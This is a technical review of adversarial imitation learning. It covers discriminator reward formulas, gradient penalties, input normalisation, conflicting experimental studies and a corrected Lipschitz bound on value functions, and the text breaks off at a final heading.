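"Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning" also plots the learned rewards for Humanoid on a two-dimensional projection of the state-action space. WAIL's reward rose smoothly towards the demonstrations, while GAIL's, with 25 demonstrations, was almost constant nearly everywhere. The comparison favours WAIL because the plots show its raw score but GAIL's reward after the sigmoid and logarithm, which can flatten the reward even where the logit has a clear slope. Plotting GAIL's logit would have shown how much of the difference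 comes from the training objective and how much from the reward formula.

Unlike a logit, a Wasserstein score has the disadvantage of giving the reward an arbitrary zero point. The loss contains only the difference between two mean scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither the loss nor the gradient penalty. With the cross-entropy loss, by contrast, a logit of zero means that the pair is equally common in the two datasets.

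In *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) show how much this can matter. They trained a Wasserstein discriminator with a gradient penalty and converted its score x into a reward in six ways. They trained the policies with PPO on three simulated tasks, using 1, 5, 10 or 50 demonstrations.

| Reward | Sign | HalfCheetah | The other two tasks |
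|---|---|---|---|
| exp(x) | Positive | Worked | Worked |
| σ(x) | Positive | Worked | Worked |
| -log(1-σ(x)) | Positive | Worked | Worked |
| x | Either | Worked | About as poor as random actions |
| log σ(x) | Negative | Worked | About as poor as random actions |
| -exp(-x) | Negative | Worked with one demonstration, less well with more | Failed |

Here σ is the sigmoid, although σ(x) is not a probability under this loss. The paper's closing remark that the raw score x suits two of the three tasks contradicts its detailed results, in which x worked only on HalfCheetah.

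The sign of the reward explains these results better than its smoothness. If x is 1-Lipschitz, the slope of σ(x) is at most 1/4 and the slope of exp(x) is unbounded, yet both rewards worked on all three tasks. The rewards that can be negative worked only where the policy could not end the episode early. With an arbitrary zero point, x may well be negative on all of the policy's data, even though Zhang and colleagues call it "unbiased" because it can be positive or negative. Positive rewards are not a complete solution either, since part of their success may come from rewarding survival. The experiment used an on-policy algorithm, so it provides little evidence about how smooth a reward needs to be for bootstrapping.

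### Scores that ran to large negative values

The arbitrary zero point causes a different problem when the learned reward is only part of the total. *HumanMimic* (Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated full-sized humanoid to walk and run at commanded speeds. The reward was a weighted sum of a speed-matching term and a style term, exp(f), for moving like the human recordings. With an ordinary Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty, the score f of the policy's motions quickly became large and negative, so the style term was almost zero, and the robot did not learn natural motion.

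The penalty may have been working as intended. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by 28 between two points that are 28 apart, and the exponential turns this into a ratio of more than a trillion between their rewards. Subtracting 10 from every score would leave the discriminator's loss unchanged but divide every style reward by about 22,000, so the balance between style and speed would depend on a constant offset that training does not determine.

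Tang and colleagues replaced f in the loss with tanh(ηf), which they call a soft boundary, and made the gradient penalty one-sided. The tanh levels off for large positive and negative scores, so making them more extreme barely changes the loss. It also makes the zero point meaningful, because adding a constant to every score now changes the loss.

They recommend values of η between 0.1 and 0.5, and the reward differs widely across this range. With η = 0.5, the incentive to push a score further from zero has halved once the score reaches -1.76, where the style reward is 0.17. With η = 0.1, it halves only at -8.8, where the style reward is 0.00015. The upper end of the range therefore seems safer if the reward is exponential. The drawback is that the loss no longer measures the Wasserstein distance. Its two terms can differ by at most 2, so it levels off when the policy is very far from the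 recordings.

Tang and colleagues compared three losses with the same settings and random seeds. Training failed with the plain Wasserstein loss. With cross-entropy, the style reward fluctuated considerably, and in one example the robot learned only to walk on tiptoe. Training was most stable with the soft-boundary version, and the robot learned to stand, walk and run. They trained only once with each loss, and the soft-boundary version changed both the loss and the penalty, so it is not clear which change mattered more.

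For imitation without a task reward, the cross-entropy logit with a gradient penalty is a simpler choice than a Wasserstein score. It has a meaningful zero point and the same control over its slope, whereas a Wasserstein score needs an extra rule, such as the soft boundary, to fix its zero.

### Input scale

A slope constraint limits how much the discriminator's output can change per unit of input, so the units determine which differences it can use. Suppose that in the demonstrations a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians and a joint velocity has a standard deviation of 10 radians per second. Errors of 0.1 radians in the angle and 2 radians per second in the velocity are equally unusual, at 0.2 standard deviations each. If the logit is 1-Lipschitz in the raw inputs, the angle error can change it by at most 0.1, while the velocity error can change it by up to 2. The discriminator's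 output will tend to depend mostly on velocities and may barely respond to wrong angles. If we divide each input by its standard deviation and apply the same constraint, either error can change the logit by at most 0.2.

In WAIL, this choice is explicit because the distance d(x, y) appears in the penalty. Xiao and colleagues used Euclidean distance, but they suggest that d could reflect knowledge of the task or be learned. Rescaling the inputs of any other Lipschitz discriminator has the same effect as choosing a different d.

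The inputs also share a single limit on the logit's slope. If the logit is 1-Lipschitz and its slope with respect to the state is 0.8, its slope with respect to the action can be at most 0.6, because the squares of the two slopes add up to at most 1. Repeating an input lets the logit respond to it more steeply. Tang and colleagues feed their discriminator several consecutive states, so a quantity that hardly changes between them, such as the height of the robot's body, is repeated with nearly the same value. With four states, the logit can respond to such a quantity twice as steeply as with one.

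Normalisation can go wrong when an input hardly varies in the demonstrations. If an expert robot's body height has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a fall of 80 centimetres is 40 standard deviations. The discriminator can then easily detect a fall, but tiny, harmless differences in height will also look significant. Clipping normalised values at 5, a common precaution, would make a drop of 10 centimetres look the same as a drop of 80. Setting a minimum standard deviation, based on what matters physically, avoids both problems.

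With online normalisation, the limit in the original units also drifts as the statistics change. If a velocity has a standard deviation of 0.2 while the robot is falling over and 2 once it can run, a limit of 1 on the normalised input is a limit of 5 in those units at first and 0.5 later. The normalised demonstrations also shift, although the recordings are fixed, so the discriminator has to keep relearning where they are.

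Blondé and colleagues found that online normalisation of the discriminator's input mostly hurt performance, and kept it only for the policy and value function, where they consider it important. Their k = 1 therefore applies to inputs in the simulator's own units.

Orsini and colleagues compared unnormalised inputs with inputs normalised using either fixed statistics from the demonstrations or online statistics from the policy. This choice often affected performance much more than the reward function or the learning algorithm did. Normalisation helped considerably in some environments and hurt considerably in others, and neither fixed nor online statistics were consistently better. Because they normalised the inputs of the policy, the value function and the discriminator together, these results do not show how much of the effect came from the discriminator.

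The regulariser and the normalisation interacted so strongly that Orsini and colleagues chose the normalisation separately for each regulariser and environment in their final comparison. Doing the same is advisable in practice. For the discriminator, fixed statistics from the demonstrations are a sensible starting point because they keep the meaning of k constant throughout training. The policy and value function can still use online statistics.

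## Experiments on whether off-policy imitation needs the constraint

Two studies tested off-policy imitation with and without a limit on the discriminator's slope and reached conflicting conclusions. In 2020, Blondé and colleagues found that a gradient penalty was necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance. A year later, Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four of the same five tasks without any explicit regulariser. The most likely reason is that Orsini and colleagues tried much lower learning rates for the discriminator, although neither study tested this directly.

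### One configuration on five tasks

Blondé and colleagues used SAM with some of TD3's improvements. They ran off-policy experiments on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and a double-pendulum balancing task. They tested Humanoid, the hardest task in the same suite, only on-policy.

The experts were policies trained with PPO, typically for about 20 million steps. For each task, every method received the same ten demonstrations, with only one step in every twenty kept.

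The researchers repeated each experiment with five base seeds. Each run used 16 parallel workers, which averaged their gradients before every update and so always had identical networks. Each method therefore has only five independent results, although the researchers describe the setup as 80 seeds in effect. The shaded bands in the plots cover half a standard deviation on either side of the mean, which makes the methods look more clearly separated than the usual full standard deviation would.

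Runs lasted a fixed 12 or 48 hours, regardless of how many environment steps they completed. The gradient penalty slows each discriminator update, so the time limit puts it at a slight disadvantage and cannot explain why it did better. However, the runs could have ended before a slow-learning unpenalised policy succeeded.

The other settings stayed the same throughout. The most important one here is the discriminator's learning rate of 0.0005, twice the rate used for the policy and the value function.

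### Results with and without the penalty

Without a penalty, the policy collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation raised returns slightly, and adding label smoothing raised them considerably, but they stayed far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the policy reached near-expert returns, and label smoothing then added very little. The penalty made a large difference on every task except the double pendulum, the easiest one.

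Label smoothing here means replacing the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2. The average label is 0.95, so for an expert pair that the policy never visits, the expected loss is lowest at D = 0.95, which is a logit of 2.9. Without smoothing, the loss would keep falling as the logit grew. Smoothing therefore limits peaks in the reward -log(1-D) to about 3, but it doesn't limit how steeply the reward rises to them.

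Without the penalty, Blondé and colleagues tried label smoothing only with spectral normalisation, which already limits the slope. Smoothing still led to a large improvement, which suggests that the slope was not the only problem. A 1-Lipschitz logit can still reach high values at the demonstrations if they are far from the policy's data, and smoothing prevents that.

The policy learned very little with spectral normalisation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a Lipschitz constraint is sufficient. Spectral normalisation keeps the slope of D at or below about 1/4 everywhere, well within the limit of 1 that the gradient penalty is meant to enforce.

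One possible explanation is that spectral normalisation constrained the discriminator too tightly. The penalty pulls the slope of D towards 1, which requires a logit slope of at least 4. Wherever the penalised discriminator reached this target, its logit was at least four times as steep as spectral normalisation allows. Multiplying the normalised network's output by 4 or more would have tested this explanation.

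This explanation cannot hold in general, because Orsini and colleagues got their best overall results from spectral normalisation with the same constant of 1. But their best discriminator had one hidden layer instead of two, so it had one fewer normalised matrix that could reduce its slope. They also rescaled the inputs in some environments, which changes how strict the constraint is.

### The same comparison on-policy

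Blondé and colleagues also ran the original on-policy GAIL with and without the penalty, for 12 hours per run. This time the policy could reach peak performance without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah it did so sooner than with it. The penalty sped up learning on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid, where it gave the best performance.

They interpret the contrast as support for their view that a peaked reward is so harmful because of bootstrapping, which the original GAIL avoids. The contrast is consistent with this, but SAM also differs from GAIL in that it trains its discriminator on data from old policies and uses a deterministic policy. Any of these differences could make the penalty more important.

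A cleaner test would keep the off-policy algorithm and vary only the number of actual rewards in each value target, with and without the penalty. If bootstrapping is the cause, the unpenalised policy should do worse with one reward per target than with the ten Blondé and colleagues used, and better with fifty. The results would need careful interpretation, because an off-policy target with many stored rewards partly measures older policies.

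The Humanoid result suggests that the need for the constraint may depend as much on the difficulty of the task as on the type of algorithm. Humanoid has 393 input dimensions, compared with 23 for HalfCheetah, so its discriminator has many more ways to separate the expert's data from the policy's. Orsini and colleagues, using off-policy algorithms, also found that regularisation helped on Humanoid.

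### Positive-unlabelled losses and Random Expert Distillation

Another possibility is to train the discriminator differently so that it overfits less. Blondé and colleagues compared SAM with two such methods.

The first was the positive-unlabelled loss of Xu and Denil. Instead of treating all of the policy's data as negative examples, it assumes that a share η of that data is expert-like, and subtracts the contribution that this share should make to the loss:

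L = η E_expert[-log D] + max(-β, E_policy[-log(1-D)] - η E_expert[-log(1-D)])

The constant β limits how negative the second part can become.

No policy trained with this loss came close to the expert on any task. On Hopper, the return levelled off at about 1,000, compared with the expert's 4,112. The policy had learned little more than to stay upright until the time limit.

The formula suggests one reason this loss could need a slope limit even more than cross-entropy does. While the limit β is inactive, the two expert terms add up to -ηh, where h is the logit. Cross-entropy on an expert pair levels off as h grows, but -ηh keeps falling at the same rate, so on separable data the incentive to raise the logit at the demonstrations never weakens.

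The comparison was not a thorough test of the method, though. Blondé and colleagues note that the method's inventors designed it for tasks with camera images. Blondé and colleagues also used only η = 0.25, whereas Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most tasks.

The second alternative, Random Expert Distillation (RED), has no discriminator. It trains a neural network on the expert's data to reproduce the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network predicts well near the demonstrations and badly elsewhere, so a small prediction error indicates expert-like behaviour and earns a high reward. This training ends before the policy's training begins, so the reward function stays fixed while the policy trains.

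RED's policies levelled off below the expert on every task. Once a policy was fairly similar to the expert, all its rewards were nearly equal, so they gave little incentive to do more than survive until the end of the episode. A fixed reward avoids training the policy against a changing objective, but it cannot become more discriminating as the policy improves.

RED is sensitive to the scale of the prediction error, and its official implementation sets a separate scale for each task, spanning four orders of magnitude. Blondé and colleagues replaced these scales with automatic rescaling because they wanted a method that needed no per-task tuning. That is reasonable, but RED might have done better with its original scales.

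### A search over thousands of configurations

Orsini and colleagues chose each run's settings at random and looked at which choices the successful runs had in common. Five of their ten tasks were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The other five came from Adroit, in which a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had one version with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with human demonstrations. Every task had 11 demonstrations, again with only every twentieth step kept.

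They compared seven regularisers with no regulariser at all:

- Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty limit the discriminator's slope directly.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units or inputs at each training step.
- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update.
- Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy pairs, with labels blended in the same proportion.
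- The positive-unlabelled loss is the one described above.
- An entropy bonus lowers the loss when the discriminator is less certain.

The first sweep covered 12,083 configurations per task. After clearly inferior options were removed, a second sweep covered 25,334 configurations per task, using only off-policy algorithms. About 3,170 of these had no discriminator regulariser.

They evaluated each policy ten times during training and averaged the results, so a configuration scored well only if it learned quickly. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 1 to the expert. They reported the 95th percentile of the scores for each regulariser. This is roughly the score someone could expect from the best of 13 random configurations, because the chance that at least one of them reaches the top 5% is about one half.

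Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay performed about equally, and only slightly worse. This comparison favours methods that are easy to tune, because each regulariser's settings were also random. However, the ranking stayed the same with the best settings for each regulariser.

They then fixed the other settings at their best values and ran every regulariser with 30 random seeds, choosing the discriminator's learning rate and the input normalisation separately for each regulariser and environment. Regularisation made little or no difference on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, but it helped on harder tasks, where several regularisers usually performed about equally well. Spectral normalisation was among the best on all tasks except the two with human demonstrations, where the positive-unlabelled loss did better.

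Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which fits the researchers' suspicion that these demonstrations are easier to overfit. Orsini and colleagues point out that people behave less consistently than trained policies. A person may pause to think before acting, for example, and a discriminator could learn to recognise such pauses even though copying them would not help the policy with the task. Only two tasks used human demonstrations, so it is hard to know how general this finding is.

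### Why the results conflict

The two studies differed in much more than the number of runs:

| | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Settings | One main configuration | 25,334 random configurations per task |
| Discriminator's learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.000001 to 0.0003 |
| Discriminator's hidden layers | 2 | 1 to 3, with 1 best |
| Reward | -log(1-D) | Three formulas, with the logit best overall |
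| Limit on training | Wall-clock time | Environment steps |

The learning rate is the most important difference. Without a regulariser, Orsini and colleagues got their best results at a discriminator learning rate of 0.000001. This rate is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy and 500 times lower than the discriminator rate that Blondé and colleagues used, which is above the whole range Orsini and colleagues tested. An additional sweep with rates below 0.000001 brought no further improvement.

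The positive-unlabelled loss and the entropy bonus also worked best at the lowest learning rate, while the other five regularisers were not very sensitive to the rate. Orsini and colleagues note that only these two change just the loss and not the network's internals. They suspect that a very low learning rate acts as a regulariser when nothing else does.

The formulas support this. On separable data, the positive-unlabelled loss can keep falling as the logits at the demonstrations grow. The entropy bonus limits the logits, but only at a very high value. At the strength that worked best, 0.03, the loss on an expert pair that the policy never visits is lowest at a logit of about 33. Neither method does much to stop the discriminator from becoming overconfident, so both depend on slow training.

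Adam usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. By a rough calculation, a weight can therefore move by at most about 0.1 over 100,000 updates at a rate of 0.000001, but by up to 50 at a rate of 0.0005. For comparison, the first-layer weights of a HalfCheetah discriminator start with values of up to 0.36 under the initialisation that Orsini and colleagues used. At the lower rate, the network stays close to its random starting point for a long time and cannot build steep peaks. This protection weakens as training continues, since even at that rate a weight could move by 10 over ten million updates.

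Blondé and colleagues therefore probably showed only that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty, or something equivalent, at a learning rate that is high for an unregularised discriminator. They limit their claim to their own experimental and computational setting, although the paper's title does not.

The two sweeps give another reason to be cautious about a failure in one configuration, since a method can easily fail for reasons that have little to do with the discriminator's slope. The 90th percentile of scores across all configurations rose from 0.18 in the first sweep to 0.90 in the second on Ant, and from 0.06 to 0.51 on Humanoid. Both sweeps used the same range of discriminator regularisers and learning rates, so the improvement must have come mainly from other changes, such as removing PPO, small value networks and a poor reward formula.

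But the 95th percentile describes well-chosen configurations, not typical ones. Suppose a regularised discriminator works in 60% of configurations and an unregularised one in only 6%, and both perform equally well when they work. Their 95th percentiles could be almost the same, although the regularised one is ten times as likely to work on the first attempt.

Orsini and colleagues used the task's true reward to choose the best settings. Someone with a real imitation problem usually has no such reward, so they cannot easily find out that 0.000001 is the right learning rate. A regulariser that works over a wide range of learning rates is therefore useful even if careful tuning could replace it.

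The learning rate is only the best candidate explanation for the conflict. Orsini and colleagues did not rerun the earlier configuration with a lower rate, and differences in the network, the reward and the input scale may also have contributed. Repeating the unpenalised 2020 runs with the discriminator's learning rate lowered in steps from 0.0005 to 0.000001 would largely settle the question.

### Whether other regularisers also limit the slope

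Blondé and colleagues replied in the 2022 journal version of their paper that the two studies complement each other. They argued that dropout, weight decay and mixup indirectly encourage small slopes, so the success of these methods also supports the case for a smooth reward.

This argument is strongest for weight decay. Orsini and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks each weight separately from the gradient step. This shrinkage offsets further growth once a weight reaches about 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength. They found that λ = 10 worked best. This setting keeps every weight below about 0.1, much as weight clipping would. For their best discriminator, which had 64 hidden units, the logit's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most about 3 on HalfCheetah and 13 on Humanoid. The actual slopes are probably much lower.

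The case is weaker for dropout. Blondé and colleagues cite a result that dropout with rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 - r, but the weights can grow to compensate. Most current implementations also scale the remaining units by 1/(1 - r) during training, which cancels the factor. Dropout may still make the function smoother, because it discourages the network from relying on any single unit, but it does not limit the slope.

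Mixup trains the discriminator towards a gradual reward more directly than the other methods do. At a point 30% of the way from a policy pair to an expert pair, the label is 0.3, so the ideal D along an isolated line rises evenly from 0 to 1. Orsini and colleagues do not include mixup in the group just behind spectral normalisation, though it should have been one of the best methods if a smooth path to the expert were all that mattered. However, lines between different pairs can cross and give conflicting labels at the same point, so the discriminator may not learn this even rise.

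The reply does not cover the two cases that are hardest to reconcile with the claim. One is the discriminator with no regulariser and a low learning rate, which worked well on four tasks. The other is the positive-unlabelled loss, which did best with human demonstrations although nothing in its formula favours a small slope. A low learning rate may limit slopes too, but if every successful method counts as a Lipschitz constraint for that reason, no experiment could contradict the claim.

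Any trained network has some finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, so saying that the reward must be Lipschitz means little. The claim becomes testable only if it includes a number, such as "the policy fails if the slope of D at the policy's own state-action pairs is usually above 3", and specifies the input scale.

Blondé and colleagues measured the slope of D at the pairs the policy visited during evaluation. They converted it into a score, exp(-max(0, ‖∇D‖ - 1)²), which is 1 if the slope is at most 1 and falls towards 0 for steeper slopes. Scores of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.02 correspond to slopes of about 1.6, 2.5 and 3.

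With the interpolating penalty and λ = 10, the score was close to 1 on every task. The two penalties that add large noise gave scores between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the task, and without a penalty the score was close to 0. Lowering λ also lowered the score. Returns followed roughly the same order, and Blondé and colleagues conclude that the score predicts the return well.

With the unpenalised discriminator, the score was close to 0, so D must have been steep at many of the pairs that the policy visited. If D had been flat around the policy's data, its slope there would have been close to 0 and the score close to 1. Since D can only take values between 0 and 1, it cannot keep a slope of 3 for more than a third of a unit in one direction. The reward in these runs was therefore probably jagged around the policy, rather than flat as in the standard account of a saturated discriminator.

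The relationship between score and return is only a correlation. Changing the penalty changes the slope, but it also changes the discriminator's accuracy and the size of the rewards, and any of these could affect the return. Spectral normalisation is the obvious test case because it guarantees a score of 1 if the implementation works as described. Its return was still poor, so a high score is not enough for success.

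The unregularised runs of Orsini and colleagues could be used to test whether a low score always leads to failure. If the slope of D was small in their successful runs at a learning rate of 0.000001, then slow training works at least partly by keeping the reward smooth, and the general claim still holds. If the slope was large and the policy still matched the expert, the claim is wrong. They did not report slopes, but measuring them requires only one extra gradient computation on a batch of the policy's data.

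### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Blondé and colleagues state in *Noise-Guided Transport* (ICML 2026) that GAN-based imitation methods need careful regularisation, especially off-policy. Two of the paper's three authors also wrote the 2020 study, so this is not an independent view.

Their new method develops the idea behind RED. It keeps the fixed random network and the trainable one that tries to match it, but continues to train the second network while the policy learns. If m(x) is the mismatch between the two networks' outputs, the loss is

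L = E_expert[m(x)] - E_policy[m(x)]

Training therefore reduces the mismatch on expert data and increases it on the policy's data. The reward is exp(-m(x)), which lies between 0 and 1. Blondé and colleagues argue that RED performed poorly because it learned its reward entirely in advance and only from positive examples, and the second term of the loss addresses both problems.

The Noise-Guided Transport loss, like that of any Wasserstein discriminator, has no minimum without a Lipschitz constraint. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so it has no such requirement. The method's success therefore shows that a constrained reward can work well with very little data, but not that a cross-entropy discriminator needs the same constraint.

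The paper offers a statistical argument that may be relevant to both. The probability that the loss on a finite sample differs from its true value by more than a given amount falls exponentially with sample size, and faster if the Lipschitz constant is small. This matters when there are as few as 20 expert transitions, because a steep function can take extreme values at individual points that don't reflect the expert's general behaviour. A cross-entropy discriminator has the same problem, although the proof is for a different loss.

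*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) is a more independent source, but it reports informally that spectral normalisation seemed to help, which is weak evidence that imitation fails without it.

Zhu and Wang's 2026 robot experiments are indirect evidence that learning rates matter. Their policy began to improve when they raised its learning rate 25-fold, which slows the discriminator relative to the policy, just as lowering the discriminator's rate does. They trained on-policy and changed other settings too, so the comparison is only approximate.

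## How the slope of the reward bounds the slope of the value function

Blondé and colleagues suggest that a gradient penalty helps off-policy imitation both directly, by smoothing the reward, and indirectly, by smoothing the value function. To support the indirect effect, they prove that limiting the slope of the reward also limits the slope of the value function, as long as the environment and the policy do not amplify small changes too much. The general idea is correct, but an error in the proof makes the published bound too small. A correct bound dates from 2010, though it is rarely finite for a walking robot.

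### Following a small change through an episode

Suppose the environment is deterministic, with next state f(s,a), and the policy always chooses the action μ(s). The slope of the reward is at most δ. Let A be the largest factor by which f can stretch a small change in the state-action pair, and B the largest factor by which μ can stretch a small change in the state. If we move the starting pair by a small distance ε, the effect on Q builds up as follows:

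1. The first reward changes by at most δε.
2. The next state changes by at most Aε.
3. The next action changes by at most B times as much, or ABε. By Pythagoras, the next state-action pair therefore moves by at most A√(1+B²)·ε.
4. Every later step can multiply the distance by A√(1+B²) again. If we call this factor G, the reward k steps later changes by at most δG^k·ε.
5. Q discounts that reward by γ^k, so Q changes by at most δε(1 + γG + (γG)² + ...).

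If γG is below 1, the sum is finite and gives the bound

slope of Q ≤ δ/(1 - γA√(1+B²))

For example, with A = 0.8, B = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the slope of Q is at most 8.7δ.

Blondé and colleagues call the growth in step 4 "compounding variations" and compare it to the compounding errors of behavioural cloning. If N steps remain in the episode, the sum has N terms, so changes early in an episode have the most time to grow.

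### The error in the published bound

Blondé and colleagues published a bound of δ/√(1-γ²C), where C = A²·max(1,B²). The bound applies when γ²C is below 1. In the example above, it gives 1.6δ instead of 8.7δ.

In two places in their proof, they replace the squared length of a sum with the sum of the squared lengths, citing the triangle inequality. That inequality, ‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖, does not hold in general when the lengths are squared. If x and y are both 1, the square of their sum is 4, while the sum of their squares is 2. The replacement is exact for vectors at right angles and too small for vectors that point in similar directions. Similar directions are likely here, because a robot that starts slightly higher often stays slightly higher for many steps, which shifts many rewards the same way. The 2022 journal version of the paper by Blondé and colleagues contains both steps unchanged.

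A simple environment contradicts the bound. Let the state be a single number that never changes, so f(s,a) = s, and let μ(s) = 0 and r = δs. Then A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. With γ = 0.99, Q = δs(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = 100δs, so its slope is 100δ. The published bound is about 7.1δ, while the corrected one is exactly 100δ.

The table compares the two bounds for other values of A, with B = 0 and γ = 0.99:

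| A | Published bound | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2δ | 2.0δ |
| 0.9 | 2.2δ | 9.2δ |
| 1 | 7.1δ | 100δ |
| 1.01 | 71δ | 10,000δ |
| 1.1 | Infinite | Infinite |

When B = 0, the two bounds become infinite at the same value of A. Otherwise, the published bound can be finite when the true slope is infinite. Suppose the next state is 0.566(s + a) and the policy is μ(s) = s, so A = 0.8 and B = 1. After the first step, the state grows by a factor of 1.13 per step, which is more than a discount of 0.99 offsets. With r = δs, the discounted changes in reward add up to infinity, but the published bound is 1.6δ.

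Blondé and colleagues also infer that Q must vary more than the reward because their upper bound on its slope is larger than δ, but an upper bound cannot show this. For example, if the state changes sign at every step, so that f(s,a) = -s, and again μ(s) = 0 and r = δs, the later rewards partly cancel the first one and the slope of Q is only about 0.5δ.

With the correction, the bound is still proportional to δ, and small changes can still compound through the environment and the policy.

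### Earlier results on Lipschitz decision processes

Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, had already proved a bound of the corrected form:

L_Q = L_r/(1 - γL_p(1+L_π)), if γL_p(1+L_π) < 1

Here L_Q, L_r, L_p and L_π are Lipschitz constants of Q, the reward, the environment and the policy. Their proof adds slopes rather than squared slopes. If Q over n steps has slope L, then Q over n + 1 steps has slope at most L_r + γL_p(1+L_π)L, and repeating this gives the formula. The factor is 1 + L_π instead of √(1+B²) because they define the distance between two state-action pairs as the state distance plus the action distance. Their result also covers random environments, where L_p bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance between next-state distributions.

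This bound cannot be improved in general. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) gives an example with only one action. The state is multiplied by 1.15 at every step and clipped to the range from -1 to 1, and the reward equals the state. With γ = 0.75, the slope of the value function at zero is 1/(1 - 0.75 × 1.15), or 7.27, which is the value the 2010 formula gives. The formula of Blondé and colleagues would give about 2.0.

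Maran and colleagues call the condition for a finite bound "very demanding and often unrealistic". It requires a discount factor far below 1, an environment where the same actions bring different states closer together, or a policy that hardly reacts to the state. Even a policy that ignores the state is not enough if the environment moves states further apart.

### Policies that stabilise the environment

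The formulas above multiply worst-case slopes, so a steeper policy always makes the bound larger. But a real controller often reacts to the state to cancel a disturbance, which makes the value function smoother.

Suppose the next state is 1.2s + a and the policy is μ(s) = -0.7s. The policy stabilises an unstable system, halving every deviation at each step, since 1.2s - 0.7s = 0.5s. But A = 1.56 and B = 0.7, so G = 1.91, and the corrected bound is infinite for γ = 0.99. If the policy always output zero, B would be zero, but deviations would grow by 20% per step.

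A better approach is to treat the environment and policy as one system that maps s to f(s,μ(s)). Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, show that the value of a state is Lipschitz if the distance between two trajectories grows by at most a factor L per step and L is below 1/γ. In deterministic environments, this gives

slope of Q ≤ δ + γAδ√(1+B²)/(1 - γL)

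In the example L = 0.5, and the slope of Q is at most 4.7δ.

This casts doubt on Blondé and colleagues' suggestion that a gradient penalty on the policy could help by reducing B. Such a penalty can remove jitter, but if it also weakens the policy's corrections, L rises and the value function can become steeper.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a condition between these two, γ(L_s + L_π·L_a) < 1, where L_s and L_a bound the environment's response to the state and to the action separately. The policy's slope adds little to the sum when actions have little effect, but the condition still ignores cancellation. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.99 × (1.2 + 0.7) = 1.88.

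*DeepMDP* (2019) bounds the slope of the optimal policy's value function without using the policy's slope. If two states are close, the agent can take the same action in both, so the best achievable values cannot differ much even if the best actions do. An optimal policy can therefore switch abruptly between actions without making the value function steep. This result does not carry over to the imperfect policies that occur during training.

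### Contacts and infinite bounds

Contacts are the main reason to expect a large A in robotics. When a robot's foot is about to touch the ground, lowering it by 1 millimetre may make it land one time step earlier and change its vertical velocity after that step by 1 metre per second. Measured in metres and metres per second, the difference has been multiplied by 1,000. With perfectly rigid contacts, the velocity would jump, so A would be infinite.

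Even mild amplification soon makes the bound useless. With A = 1.1, B = 0 and γ = 0.99, the corrected bound is about 57,000δ when 100 steps remain and about 10^38 δ when 1,000 steps remain. For comparison, if every reward lies between 0 and 5, two values differ by at most 500.

Blondé and colleagues make the problem worse by measuring A with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries in a matrix of derivatives. The derivation above needs only the largest singular value, which can be much smaller. For example, if Hopper's 11 state variables stayed the same from one step to the next, the largest singular value would be 1, but the Frobenius norm would be √11, or about 3.3. Their γ²C would then be about 10.8, even though the slope of Q would be at most 100δ.

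The bound is probably infinite for the real Hopper with either measure. In one experiment, Blondé and colleagues reduced the reward wherever the Frobenius norm for a learned model of Hopper's dynamics exceeded 6 or 7. They wanted thresholds that would penalise some but not all actions, so the norm presumably often exceeded these values. With 11 state variables, a Frobenius norm of 6 implies a largest singular value of at least 1.8, far above the limit of 1/0.99.

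Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that the value function can have a finite slope even when the bound is infinite. The worst case may never occur, or the policy may stabilise the robot. But in the example of Maran and colleagues, raising γ from 0.75 to 0.9 does make the value function infinitely steep at zero. Harder and Peitz give a more extreme case, in which the state x moves to 4x(1-x). The reward is simply x, yet the value function has no derivative anywhere for any γ from 0.5 up to 1.

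Harder and Peitz prove a weaker guarantee for L above 1/γ when the states are bounded. The value function is then Hölder continuous, which means that the difference between two values is at most a constant times the distance between the states raised to the power β = ln(1/γ)/ln L. With L = 1.15 and γ = 0.9, β is about 0.75, so the bound for two states 0.01 apart is proportional to 0.03 instead of 0.01. With L = 2 and γ = 0.99, β is only 0.0145. Since 0.01^0.0145 is 0.94, the bound is then nearly as loose for neighbouring states as for distant ones.

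### True and learned value functions

All these results concern the true Q for a fixed reward and policy. In practice, the algorithm trains a network to estimate Q while the reward and policy are both changing. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect their result to apply better as the estimate improves. However, a network can estimate Q accurately on the stored data and still have peaks between the data points, and training pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated values.

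The bound also requires the reward's slope to be at most δ along every trajectory, which a gradient penalty on D does not guarantee. Even when the slope is at most δ, the bound is finite only if small changes compound slowly enough.

The theorem therefore makes Blondé and colleagues' explanation plausible but does not establish it for their robots. Measuring the slope of the learned value function with and without the discriminator's penalty would be more informative.

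### What happens when every reward is halved

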